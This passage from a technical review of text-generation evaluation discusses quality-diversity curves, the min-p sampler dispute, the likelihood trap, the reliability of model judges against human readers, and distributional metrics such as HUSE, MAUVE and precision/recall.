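| 1.3 | 8 | 4.0 | 6 | 5.0 | 8 | 2.0 |

An evaluator who tests A and B only at temperature 1.0 cannot rank them, because B has better quality (7.0 against 6.5) and A has better diversity (6 against 4). The table's results at other temperatures let the evaluator compare the two systems at equal diversity. At temperature 0.7, A's diversity is also 4, and its quality is 8.0 against B's 7.0. A also has better quality at diversity 2 (9.0 against 7.5) and at diversity 6 (6.5 against 5.0). A therefore dominates B, meaning that it has better quality at every level of diversity that both systems reach.

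B looked good at temperature 1.0 because its probabilities are more concentrated, as if it were already running at a lower temperature. Caccia and colleagues saw this in their GAN, whose output became much less varied as soon as training against the discriminator began. This is another reason to compare systems at equal diversity instead of equal temperature.

C has better quality at diversity 2 and 4, and A has better quality at 6 and 8. With straight lines between the points, the two curves cross at a diversity of about 4.6. Neither system is better overall, so the choice depends on the use. C would suit a shop's chatbot, where varied answers have little value, and A would suit a tool that suggests twenty plots to a novelist.

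Caccia and colleagues suggest the area under the curve for anyone who needs a single number, but when curves cross, the comparison depends on the range of diversity included. Between diversity 2 and 6, the area is 31.8 for C and 31.5 for A, but between 2 and 8 it is 39.3 for C and 42.0 for A. Caccia and colleagues also had to choose a range. On one pair of metrics, they stopped lowering the temperature when the generated text was so uniform that a model trained on it predicted human text no better than simple word counts would.

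Small gaps between curves may be due to chance. An evaluator can generate each set again with different random seeds to see how far the points move, and should treat curves as tied if the gap between them is smaller than that movement.

### Samplers that land on the same curve

The same method can compare decoding methods on one model. Nadeem and colleagues found their tie between top-k, top-p and temperature sampling by varying k, p and the temperature. They used two pairs of metrics for quality and diversity. The first was automatic and paired Corpus-BLEU with Self-BLEU. The second paired human quality ratings with n-gram entropy, which is high when a set of texts contains many different n-grams in roughly equal numbers. They used entropy because people find the diversity of a large set hard to judge, and calculated it from 50,000 texts per setting. For quality, 25 crowd workers rated each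 text from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings of the 20 who took the most time.

The tie held on both pairs. Combining top-k with temperature did not break the tie, since k = 500 at temperature 0.8 gave results very close to those of plain top-k at k = 30.

Nadeem and colleagues then looked for what the methods have in common and proved that all three share these properties:

- **Entropy reduction.** The method makes the choice of the next token less uncertain. In the "She takes the" example, the model's probabilities have an entropy of 1.8 bits, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 1.2.
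- **Order preservation.** A more probable token never becomes less probable than one ranked below it.
- **Slope preservation.** For any three tokens that remain, the gap in log probability between the top two, divided by the gap between the lower two, stays the same.

To test whether a good sampler needs these properties, the researchers designed samplers that each break one. Target entropy sampling adjusts the temperature at every step until the entropy reaches a fixed value. After "Once upon a", where the model gives "time" a probability close to 1, this makes unlikely words more probable. Its curve was far worse than the others. Noised top-k breaks slope preservation by mixing in a small random distribution, and also did worse. With a noise weight of only 0.005, it generated text about Steven Spielberg's departure from the Nobel peace prize.

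Order preservation mattered less. A sampler that removed tokens at random from anywhere in the ranking performed as well as top-k, as long as it never removed the most probable token. Two new samplers with all three properties also matched the existing methods. These results come from one small model, and Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that some undiscovered property could produce a much better sampler.

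### The dispute over min-p sampling

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Turning Up the Heat* to have found a better sampler, min-p. (This Nguyen did not write the 2021 thesis.) Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold in the "She takes the" example is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, so min-p keeps "yacht" at 0.08 and drops "spoon" at 0.02. After "Once upon a", where "time" has a probability of 0.97, the threshold rises to 0.097 and only "time" remains.

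Min-p only cuts off the tail, so at temperatures up to 1 it has all three of Nadeem's properties, and their results would predict a tie with top-p. The main claim for min-p concerns higher temperatures, which raise entropy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% with min-p at temperature 1.5 and 0.7% with top-p. At temperature 0.7, it solved 35.2% with min-p and 36.1% with top-p. Greedy decoding solved 39.4%, far more than either method did at temperature 1.5, where min-p had its large advantage.

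Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories by Meta's Llama 3 70B. Each of 54 participants read three stories per setting and rated their quality and diversity from 1 to 10. The table gives quality and then diversity scores at the higher-diversity setting. Basic sampling uses temperature alone.

| Temperature | Basic sampling | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, fraction 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
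| 1 | 7.96 / 7.66 | 7.67 / 7.04 | 8.02 / 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85 / 7.57 | 7.75 / 7.66 | 7.98 / 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83 / 7.43 | 7.11 / 7.49 | 7.57 / 7.66 |

The original paper reported scores only for top-p and min-p, and concluded that min-p scored consistently higher in all settings, with a statistically significant difference. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the published data and found that the original paper had left out the scores for basic sampling, a third of all those collected. It also found that the significance test had pooled every setting, including a low-diversity one where top-p ran at p = 0.1, which usually leaves only one or two tokens to choose from. Top-p's diversity scores in that setting were between 1.8 and 2.4.

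Schaeffer and colleagues ran a separate test for each comparison in the table: min-p against each of the other two methods, on both scores, at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 tests. Because running more tests makes a false positive more likely, they also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Min-p was then significantly better in only one comparison, on quality against basic sampling at temperature 3.

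Min-p has the higher average in all 12 comparisons, which is some evidence in its favour. But all the raters read the same three stories for each setting, so an unusually good set of stories would lift every rating. Basic sampling gives an idea of how much this matters. It has no diversity setting, yet the survey included it under both the low and high settings, and at temperature 1 its diversity score was 7.08 under one and 7.66 under the other. That gap of 0.58 is larger than 10 of min-p's 12 leads.

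### Unequal tuning

A sampler can also look better because researchers tried more settings of it. Suppose that three samplers are equally good and that each setting's score varies randomly around 50 with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers try 2 settings of the first sampler, 10 of the second and 20 of the third, the best scores will average 51.1, 53.1 and 53.7.

Schaeffer and colleagues found roughly the same proportions of settings in the min-p paper's test with a model judge, in which GPT-4 Turbo compared creative writing from each sampler with writing from basic sampling at temperature 1. The test used about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for basic sampling. Min-p's best setting won 56.5% of comparisons, and a second run of it with a different random seed won 52.9%, with a margin of error of 3.7 points.

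To remove this advantage, Schaeffer and colleagues ran 18 models on GSM8K with four samplers, 31 temperatures and, for every sampler except basic, six values of the sampler's own parameter. They drew the same number of configurations at random for each sampler, took the best score, and averaged it over 150 repetitions. Schaeffer (2025), a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 models and that top-p did better for the other three. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, the researchers repeated the sweep with a different format, and min-p did better for two models.

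In the original paper, Nguyen and colleagues gave min-p and top-p equal effort in one comparison, plotting accuracy against diversity for 20 settings of each. Min-p's best settings scored higher on both measures. Schaeffer's sweep measured only accuracy, so it does not test this result. But the plot covers a single model, and diversity here means how varied the correct solutions to maths problems are, so it is weak evidence about stories.

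Nguyen and colleagues responded by revising the paper to add the missing scores and withdraw a claim that 54,000 code repositories used min-p. They also ran a new human study with complete stories and a p of 0.9 or 0.95 for top-p, which they thought confirmed that min-p is better. Schaeffer and colleagues interpreted the new data differently. Min-p led at some high temperatures, but its quality and diversity scores there were both lower than its own scores at lower temperatures. Someone looking for the best stories would not choose those temperatures, and at the better settings min-p had no clear lead.

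Both sides accept that min-p can help at high temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues limit their conclusion to the evidence in the original paper and the results they produced with its code. Ding, Li and colleagues propose another sampler in *Min-k Sampling*, arguing that top-k, top-p and min-p are all extremely sensitive to temperature. If so, a comparison at one temperature is weak evidence about any of them.

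### Single points in a 2026 paper

*Denoising Time Matters* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in a sequence of masked tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Its method, TAPS, adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt during the early steps, then fades it out. The early steps largely determine what a text is about, so the noise should lead to different stories, while the later steps can still produce clean wording.

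The main tables give one point per method, all at temperature 1.0. For 250 story prompts with 16 outputs each, TAPS raised the semantic diversity of the model LLaDA, measured as average embedding distance, from 34.8 to 41.0. The average of GPT-4o's four quality ratings stayed at 5.93. Top-k scored 32.8 on diversity and min-p 32.2, both below ordinary sampling, as expected, since removing unlikely tokens tends to lower diversity at a fixed temperature. Users can raise the temperature to compensate, but the main tables don't include results for this. The researchers tried three values each for top-k, top-p and min-p and reported only the best-performing one.

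An appendix adds results at temperatures of 0.8 and 1.5 for 50 creative-writing prompts. Two points are too few for a full curve, and the results at 1.0 cannot serve as a third because they come from a larger set of prompts. The table gives semantic diversity, then the average of the four quality ratings. TraDo is a second diffusion model, which writes in short blocks.

| Model | Temperature | Ordinary sampling | TAPS |
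|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.8 | 20.7 / 5.0 | 24.6 / 5.1 |
| LLaDA | 1.5 | 32.4 / 3.9 | 32.1 / 4.8 |
| TraDo | 0.8 | 20.3 / 5.5 | 20.4 / 5.6 |
| TraDo | 1.5 | 23.2 / 2.4 | 24.0 / 3.7 |

For LLaDA, the two points support the paper's claim. A straight line between the ordinary model's points gives a quality of about 4.7 at a diversity of 24.6, where TAPS scores 5.1. At a diversity of about 32, TAPS's quality is higher by nearly 1. For TraDo, TAPS makes almost no difference at temperature 0.8. It leads at 1.5, but its quality there is 3.7, far below what ordinary sampling achieves at 0.8.

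## Likelihood, human raters and model judges as measures of quality

A quality-diversity curve is reliable only if its quality score is. Human ratings are slow and expensive, and the cheapest substitute is the probability a language model assigns to a text. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) compared this probability with human ratings and found that it fails as a measure of quality for the most probable texts.

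### A large test with human raters

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to generate exactly 30 tokens following the first 20 words of each of 48 web articles. They tested temperature, top-k, top-p and selective sampling, a method they introduced, at five settings each. They generated ten continuations per prompt at each setting, about 9,600 texts in total.

The raters were crowd workers who had passed a test. Of the 550 people who took it, 136 passed by labelling five sample texts correctly or nearly so. Each worker then saw five continuations of one prompt, each from a different setting, and labelled each continuation as Terrible, Bad, Passable, Decent or High Quality.

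Workers often disagreed about the label but agreed more about which of two texts was better, so the researchers turned the labels into comparisons. The better text in a pair scores +1 and the worse −1, or both score 0 if their labels match. A setting's quality is its average score. The paper's total of over 38,000 ratings comes from 1,930 sets of five texts, with ten pairs per set and each pair counted in both directions. The workers themselves assigned about 9,650 labels, roughly one per text.

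Sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities gave the most diverse texts and the worst ratings. The three standard methods, top-p, top-k and temperature, scored about the same at high diversity. At low diversity, top-p scored higher than top-k, which scored higher than temperature. Nadeem and colleagues had found that the three methods tied, so the two studies disagree only at low diversity.

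### The likelihood trap

In a separate test, workers rated 100 continuations chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities. The average rating rose with a text's log probability up to about −58 and then fell. Zhang and colleagues called this the likelihood trap. For a 30-token text, −58 is an average of −1.94 per token, or a perplexity of about 7.

One of their prompts is a complaint that a company has changed its phone menu to push customers towards email. The table shows three continuations and their perplexities, calculated from the published log probabilities.

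| Continuation | Log probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a few words about a link, then copies the prompt back almost whole | −23 | 2.2 |
| Says that callers can still leave a message, so the change is just an excuse | −86 | 18 |
| Strings together names and random letters | −229 | about 2,100 |

Perplexity correctly ranks the sensible text ahead of the gibberish, but it ranks the copied text ahead of both. Copied text has low perplexity because each repeated word is easy to predict from the first copy. If the first 6 tokens of a text have a probability of 0.1 each and the next 24, which repeat earlier words, have 0.9 each, the perplexity is 1.7. A text with no repetition and a probability of 0.1 throughout has a perplexity of 10. For the same reason, forward perplexity and acceptability kept improving in Nguyen's thesis as greedy decoding produced loops.

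Treating −58 as a general cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Overall, fewer than 0.5% of the texts sampled from the unaltered probabilities lay beyond it, but for some prompts nearly half did. The curve is also based on 100 short texts from one 2019 model.

Likelihood is an incomplete guide to quality even when it is neither very high nor very low. Zhang and colleagues paired texts that had the same total log probability, one sampled from the unaltered probabilities and one written at temperature 0.7. Both texts were 30 tokens long, so they also had the same perplexity, but workers clearly preferred the one written at temperature 0.7. Selective sampling scored worse than the standard methods for a related reason. It draws whole texts, discards those beyond the cut-off and favours the more probable of the rest.

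Evaluators still use perplexity, especially for diffusion language models, and usually compute it with GPT-2 Large. They often also measure the entropy of each text's word use to catch repetition. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, built an untrained generator that passes both checks. It repeats the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, so its output begins with commas, full stops and words like "the" and "of". Its perplexity was 19.6, against 20.7 for Plaid, a trained diffusion model, and 17.1 for real web text. Its entropy was 5.93, higher than the web text's 5.48.

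Probability may still be useful for removing the worst texts. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tested it as a filter for wrong answers to questions. Raising the cut-off improved the filter at first, but a very strict cut-off made it worse. The paper recommends setting a minimum probability rather than maximizing it.

### Steering models away from the most likely words

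If the most probable text is dull or repetitive, a decoding method could push the model towards less obvious words. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine word choices at about 100,000 positions in Wikipedia text. Standard samplers mostly took the model's first or second choice, while human writers more often used words ranked third to twelfth or lower.

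Their method changes each token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The new logit is

z + α[(z − z₀) − cσ],

where z is the token's logit, z₀ is its logit when the model has no context, c is how often the token occurred in the last 128 tokens, σ is the standard deviation of all logits at that step, and α sets the strength. Suppose α is 0.6 and σ is 2. "The" has a logit of 10, or 8 without context, and has occurred twice, so its new logit is 10 + 0.6 × (2 − 4) = 8.8. "Lighthouse" has a logit of 8, or 2 without context, and has not occurred, so it rises to 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 11.6 and overtakes "the".

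With top-p sampling on Qwen3-8B, the new method cut the share of repeated 2-grams from 81% to 59%. On LLaMA-3-8B, the share fell from 17% to 13%. Ding and colleagues collected no human ratings. They had two model judges score the texts from 1 to 5. One judge, DeepSeek V3.2, gave the new method's text the higher score in 56 of 100 cases and the ordinary text in 26. But the average score it gave rose only from 1.33 to 1.49, so most of the improved texts still scored very low.

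In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often common cut-offs would exclude the word a human writer chose. Across five open models, top-k at k = 10 excluded 18% of the writers' tokens, while k = 50 and p = 0.9 each excluded about 8%. In a separate analysis of GPT-2 models at k = 10, the rate was 42% for content words and 12% for function words such as "the".

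These figures do not show that truncation lowers quality. Top-p at 0.9 removes a little under 10% of the probability, so this cutoff should exclude a little under 10% of the writers' words if the model's probabilities are accurate. The same low-probability tail contains the gibberish that truncation is meant to remove. Garcés Arias and colleagues also compared 300 human quality ratings with a classifier's estimate of how likely each text was to be machine-written. The correlation was only 0.10 and not statistically significant, so text that statistically resembles human writing is not necessarily good.

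### Rubrics and pairwise comparisons

Many evaluators now measure quality with a model judge, which either scores one text on the criteria in a rubric or picks the better of two texts. For rubric scoring, Ding and colleagues gave their judges the prompt, a human continuation and the candidate text, and asked for scores on coherence, fluency, relevance, faithfulness to the human text and informativeness. Pairwise comparisons produce a win rate, which ranks systems but doesn't show whether any of them is good.

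The wording and format of a rubric affect the scores. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) first asked Llama 3.3 70B for eleven scores at once, including fluency, originality and surprise. The scores were too strongly correlated, as if a good impression on one criterion raised the others. They then requested each score separately, with a definition of the criterion and a description of each point on the scale.

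### How well judges agree with readers

Tutone and colleagues tested this judge on 200 short stories. People posted half of them on a Reddit forum, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the rest. A group of 115 people, from professors to readers with no academic background, rated the same stories.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, collected 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, from poems to advertisements. They kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. They then tested whether 14 models could pick the preferred text. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared a pairwise judge with human reviewers on 30 pairs. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic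 Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a 2024 test of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 against expert readers of fiction.

| Study | Judge | Agreement with human readers | Result expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutone and colleagues, human-written stories | Llama 3.3 70B | Rank correlation 0.31 on elaboration, 0.23 on creativity, 0.01 on surprise | 0 |
| Ying and colleagues | 14 models | 53.9% on average, 68.7% for the best model in English | 50% |
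| *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* | One pairwise judge | Kappa 0.08 on creative quality, 0.54 on following instructions | 0 |
| 2024 test described in the survey | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | Correlation near 0 | 0 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two raters would agree on 36% of texts by chance and actually agree on 49%, kappa is (0.49 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.20.

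Ying and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against model judges, because they excluded pairs on which the annotators had no clear preference. But their judges date from 2025 at the latest, and those in the 2024 test are older, so newer models may do better. Tutone and colleagues had only about two human ratings per story, and noise in those ratings would lower the correlation even for a perfect judge.

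A judge's low agreement with people means little unless we know how well people agree with each other on the same texts. The experts in the 2024 test agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.41, so they shared a standard that the judges did not match. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found the reverse in a small test on research reports, where the judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also found that judges track human ratings less well when the answers are of similar quality.

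### Known biases and proposed corrections

A model judge's choice can depend on which text it sees first. In the test with 30 pairs, the verdict on creative quality stayed the same in 25 pairs when the researchers swapped the order. Having the judge record evidence before deciding did not help, as the verdict then stayed the same in 24. An evaluator can run both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. But a judge with stable verdicts may still be wrong, since this one agreed with the human reviewers on only 12 of the 30 pairs.

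Model judges can favor machine-written stories more than human readers do. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, human readers gave human and machine stories similar scores for novelty, 3.03 and 3.18 out of 5, while the Llama judge gave them 4.20 and 4.90. The judge also gave every machine story a 5 for creativity, so its creativity scores could not rank the five models that wrote them. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but none of the stories came from a Llama model. Choosing a judge from a different developer than the writer would therefore not have removed the bias.

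Judges may also reward a text for being longer. These studies do not measure the effect directly, but some limit it in advance. Zhang and colleagues fixed the length at 30 tokens, and Ying and colleagues excluded pairs with large differences in length. Tutone and colleagues found a possible indirect sign of the effect. Their judge's creativity scores followed its elaboration scores most closely, while human creativity scores were more closely tied to novelty, originality and surprise.

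Another approach is to train a judge on human preferences. One such model, with only 7 billion parameters, picked the preferred text in 81.8% of the English pairs collected by Ying and colleagues. They credit the step-by-step reasoning it writes before scoring. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the result, though, because two other models of the same type scored between 50% and 63%, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English without training as a judge.

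Asking judges narrower questions may also help. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found that a judge's novelty scores predicted which text experts preferred. Each extra point of difference in novelty score multiplied the odds of being preferred by 1.88, which would raise an even chance to 65%. The judge's scores for whether expressions made sense in context did not predict the experts' choices.

A judge may also hold information that its scores don't reflect. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judges' scores for the fluency of summaries with expert ratings, and agreement was worse than chance. Simple classifiers, called probes, trained on the judges' internal activations reached an agreement of 0.42 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The method requires expert ratings for training and access to the model's internals, and the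 result for summaries may not carry over to fiction.

### What a quality score means when readers disagree

The crowd workers in the study by Zhang and colleagues agreed little with one another, with a kappa of only 0.20. To check whether the results were repeatable, the researchers sent the same 150 sets of texts to workers at midnight and again at noon. Both groups preferred top-p and strongly disliked sampling from the unaltered probabilities. Each setting's score averages labels on about 480 texts, so individual differences largely cancel out. The score is informative about a decoding setting but provides very little information about any single text.

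Averaging does not help when groups of readers want different things. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three AI models, and writers who held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree, to imitate 50 well-known authors. Readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. In one condition the models had only instructions and examples, and in the other the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The percentages for prompted AI below are converted from the published odds ratios.

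| Readers | Chose prompted AI | Kappa | Chose fine-tuned AI | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 MFA-trained readers | 27% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.67 |
| 516 college-educated general readers | 57% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.12 |

MFA-trained readers and general readers have opposite preferences on prompted AI text, so the overall result depends on who is on the panel. A panel with equal numbers of each would choose the AI text 42% of the time, while one with nine general readers for every MFA-trained reader would choose it 54% of the time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) found the same split, with experts preferring human writing to prompted AI in 82.7% of cases and lay readers preferring the AI. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier comparisons that fit this pattern, with AI writing ahead in two studies of average readers and behind in two of literary experts.

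A judge's measured accuracy depends on the panel in the same way. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) used model judges to score summaries that both experts and crowd workers had rated. One judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd's. A judge 64 times larger did not close the gap, and a panel of three experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Expert ratings varied with the system that wrote the summary, while crowd ratings varied mainly with the source article, so the two panels may have been rating different things.

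A quality score is therefore best treated as the average judgment of a particular group of readers on a particular question, and a report should name both the group and the question. Some conclusions will be safer than others. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays, and each gave all four AI models a higher average than the students, by 9 to 31 points. The readers disagreed on how the models ranked, and they agreed less on creativity than on total scores.

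## Single scores that compare generated text with human text

Ratings from people or model judges measure only quality. A quality-diversity curve also measures diversity, but it requires two metrics and many decoding settings. To get a single score, some researchers treat human writing as a probability distribution over all possible texts, and the generator with its decoding method as a second distribution. If the two were identical, the generator's texts would be as good and as varied as human texts, so the distance between the distributions could measure both quality and diversity.

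A generator can depart from human writing in quality, by writing texts that people would almost never write, such as gibberish, or in diversity, by failing to write texts that people do write. In the invented example below, people write about four topics equally often. Model X writes as well as people do, but only about the sea and war. Model Y covers all four topics, but half of its output is garbage.

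| Source | Sea | War | Love | Work | Garbage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Model X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model Y | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Similarity to human writing is a proxy for quality. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu et al., 2022) adopts it as the goal because qualities such as coherence and creativity are hard to define mathematically. One drawback is that a generator that wrote better than the people who wrote the reference text would lose points for it.

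### HUSE: how well a classifier could tell the two apart

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, base their score on a classifier that labels texts as human or machine-written, where half the texts are of each kind. Their ideal score is twice the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. The score is 1 if the distributions of human and machine text are identical, since the best classifier is then wrong half the time, and 0 if they don't overlap, since it is then never wrong.

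The best classifier attributes each text to the source more likely to produce it. For Model X, it labels every text about the sea or war as machine-written, because X generates such texts twice as often as people write them. It is wrong when a person wrote one of these texts, which happens in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of all cases. It makes no mistakes on texts about love and work, so X scores 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. For Model Y, it labels garbage as machine-written and everything else as human. It is wrong when Y generated one of the sensible texts, which also happens in 0.25 of all cases, so Y scores 0.5 too.

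This classifier needs only two numbers per text, its probability in human writing and its probability under the model. A language model can compute the second. To estimate the first, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowd workers to rate how typical the text was from 1 to 5, and averaged the ratings. For Reddit comments, this average had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often a comment occurred.

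HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) is the practical version. Each text is a point with two coordinates: its average rating, and its log probability under the model divided by its length. The classifier labels each text as human or generated according to the 16 nearest other points, and HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate. The evaluation used 100 human and 100 generated texts per system.

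HUSE can also be split into two scores. HUSE-Q uses only the human ratings, so it measures quality. HUSE-D, which measures diversity, is 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q. Raters can already spot poor texts, so any accuracy the classifier gains from the model's probabilities must come from a lack of diversity. In the example, raters would find nothing wrong with X's texts, so X has a HUSE-Q of 1 and a HUSE-D of 0.5. They would spot Y's garbage, so Y has a HUSE-Q of 0.5 and a HUSE-D of 1.

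| Task and system | HUSE | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, temperature 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Chat replies, temperature 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chat replies, temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings, temperature 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story endings retrieved from the training data | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

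Human ratings alone would have favored temperature 0.7 for headlines and chat replies, but HUSE fell at that setting because the gain in quality came with a larger loss of diversity. For example, one human headline about the Buffalo Bills football team mentioned a shake-up in the "front office". At temperature 0.7 the model was extremely unlikely to write this phrase, since it is an unusual name for a club's president and general manager.

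HUSE can show that a model's text is far from human writing but cannot prove that it is close, because the ratings only approximate the human probabilities and a classifier with better information might find differences that this one misses. The score also requires many ratings. One comparison with 200 texts and 20 ratings each takes 4,000. Using fewer texts gave similar results, but using fewer raters per text worked only for models that were easy to distinguish from people. All four tasks in the study called for a single sentence, so it did not test longer stories.

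### MAUVE: from two sets of texts to one area

Top-k and top-p sampling cause another problem for HUSE because they give many human texts a probability of zero. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) proposed a score that needs neither raters nor the model's probabilities. It is calculated from two sets of texts in six steps.

1. Collect a set of human texts and a set of generated ones. The 2021 experiments used 5,000 generated texts per setting.
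2. Convert every text into an embedding with a language model, by default GPT-2 Large.
3. Pool the embeddings and sort them into clusters with k-means, a procedure that groups nearby points around k centres. The default is k = 500.
4. Count the share of human texts in each cluster, which gives a distribution P, and the share of generated texts, which gives Q.
5. For many weights λ between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and calculate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences of Q from R and of P from R.
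6. Convert each divergence d to exp(−5d), which lies between 0 and 1, and plot each pair as a point. The points trace a curve, a rescaled form of the divergence frontier, and MAUVE is the area under it.

The KL divergence of P from R is Σ P log(P/R), summed over the clusters. It is zero if P and R are identical and grows when P puts weight on clusters where R puts little. Without the mixture, the divergence of human text from Model X would be infinite, because X never writes about love or work. The mixture contains some of both distributions, which keeps the divergence finite.

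Suppose clustering puts each topic in its own cluster and the garbage in a fifth. With λ = 0.5, the mixture of human text and X has probability 0.375 each for the sea and war, and 0.125 each for love and work. The divergence of X from the mixture is log(0.5/0.375) = 0.29. The divergence of human text from it is 0.5 × log(0.25/0.375) + 0.5 × log(0.25/0.125) = 0.14. The same calculation with Y in place of X gives 0.14 for Y and 0.29 for human text.

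| At λ = 0.5 | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of the model's text from the mixture | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Divergence of human text from the mixture | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Point on the curve | (0.24, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.24) |

The swap happens at every mixture because comparing human text with Y is the same calculation as comparing it with X, but with the roles exchanged. Merging clusters in which the two distributions have the same ratio does not change KL divergence. For X, merging leaves two groups, the topics that X covers and the topics that it omits. Human text has probability 0.5 in each group, while X's text has 1 in the first and 0 in the second. For Y, the groups are sensible text and garbage. Y's text has probability 0.5 in each, while human text has 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

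Exchanging the roles reflects the curve across the diagonal, which leaves the area unchanged, so both models get a MAUVE of about 0.28. Pillutla and colleagues (2022) prove that MAUVE(P, Q) = MAUVE(Q, P) in general. The curves still differ, so publishing the curve or the two divergences preserves information that is lost in the area.

The 2021 paper tested MAUVE on GPT-2's continuations of web texts. The table also includes an adversarial decoder that starts with random tokens and then picks tokens so that the perplexity of the whole text matches that of human writing.

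| Score | Adversarial decoder | Greedy | Unaltered sampling | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in perplexity from human text (lower is better) | 0.05 | 11.3 | 19.3 | 1.54 |
| MAUVE (higher is better) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Human preference score | not given | not given | 9.0 | 15.7 |

Perplexity ranked the adversarial text best and ranked repetitive text from greedy decoding above text from ordinary sampling. MAUVE gave both the adversarial and the repetitive text scores near zero. MAUVE also fell steadily as the texts got longer, which is consistent with these models' tendency to drift off topic, while the perplexity gap moved up and down.

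In a comparison of MAUVE with human judgement, 214 crowd workers chose the more natural of two continuations, with 90 ratings for each pair of settings. The eight settings combined four sizes of GPT-2 with two decoding methods. MAUVE's rank correlation with how human-like readers found the text was 0.95, against 0.81 for the perplexity gap and 0.60 for Self-BLEU. With eight settings, 0.95 means that the two rankings differed only in the order of two pairs of adjacent settings. Because the workers saw one text from each setting at a time, the study tested MAUVE as a measure of quality but not of diversity. In a 2026 test on other generators, MAUVE disagreed with human ratings.

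### Precision and recall: two scores from overlapping regions

*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) also compares generated text with human text, but it reports two numbers, with a method adapted from image generation. The support of a distribution is the set of texts it can produce. Precision is the share of generated texts inside the support of human text, and recall is the share of human texts inside the generator's support. All of X's texts resemble human ones but cover only half of the topics, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Y has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

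| Score | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal classifier score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MAUVE | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |

The researchers showed the same effect with real news articles. Their reference set contained articles on world news and sport. One simulated model produced only world news, and another produced equal numbers of articles on world news, sport, business and science. Both got almost the same MAUVE score, but the first had low recall and the second had low precision.

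Nobody can list all the texts that people might write, so the method estimates each support from samples. It embeds 4,000 human and 4,000 generated texts with GPT-2 Large. Around each human text it draws a ball that reaches the fourth-nearest other human text, and the union of these balls is the estimated human support. Precision is the share of generated texts that lie in at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of human texts that lie in at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated texts.

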